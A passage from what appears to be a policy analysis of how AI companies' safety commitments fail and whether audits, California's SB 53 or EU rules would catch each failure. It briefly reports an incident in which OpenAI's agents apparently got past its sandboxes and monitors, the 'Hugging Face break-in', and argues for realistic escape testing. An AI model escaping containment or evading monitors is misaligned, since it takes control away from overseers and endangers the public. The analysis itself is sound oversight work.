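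The cases show different ways a policy can fail, and an audit or a law would handle each one differently. The Hugging Face break-in shows a fifth way, in which a company has a safeguard that doesn't work.

| Failure | Example | Would a compliance audit catch it? | Would present law catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Yes, if the auditor questions the company's reading | Perhaps, if a court rejects that reading |
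| Exception | xAI's coding model | Yes, easily | Yes under SB 53, if the rule is in the legal framework |
| Delay | Google's evaluations, if the Midas Project is right | Yes, from dated records | Perhaps, under SB 53's rule on transparency reports |
| Revision | Anthropic's pause pledge | It would see the change but find no breach | Mostly no in California; partly in the EU |
| Ineffective safeguard | OpenAI's containment of its agents | Only if the audit includes realistic tests | Sometimes, often after harm |

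It is most useful for an auditor to address ambiguity before a release. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in January 2026 for its report on misalignment safeguards, the company would have had to produce the report, change the rule or explain its interpretation while it could still delay the model. After the release, OpenAI had a strong interest in interpreting the rule in the way that meant it had not broken it.

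Exceptions to a published rule are easier to detect, since an auditor needs only the rule and the test result. xAI released its coding model in August 2025, four months before SB 53 took effect, so the Attorney General couldn't have used that law against the company. A similar release today could be a violation if the company had included the numerical limit, without an exemption, in the framework the law requires. A company could avoid this by leaving numerical limits out of its framework.

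If Google released a new or substantially modified model on 12 February, SB 53 required a transparency report by that day, so a model card published a week later would have been late. Whether Google violated the law would depend on which model was running and how much Google had changed it. The company's deployment records should show both, but they aren't public.

Auditors can do less about a company weakening its policy than about any other failure. They can report the change, and customers or investors may care, but the company has still complied with the version in force. European law offers somewhat more protection, because Anthropic can't remove its commitments under the Code of Practice by editing its own policy.

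Reading records isn't enough to find an ineffective safeguard. OpenAI had sandboxes and monitors before the Hugging Face break-in, and an auditor who only confirmed that they existed, without trying to get out of the sandbox, would have missed the problem. The European Commission can now order that kind of test for models on the EU market. California is suing OpenAI after the failure, under older state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He will need evidence of what managers knew and decided, which the technical reports on the agents' behaviour don't supply by themselves.

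Even a good audit can come too late. xAI released its coding model one week after publishing the rule, and Google's alleged gap lasted seven days. An annual audit might describe both cases accurately, but many months after the public had started using the models. To prevent such failures, an independent reviewer would have to compare the test results with the rule before each major release and have the authority to delay the release.
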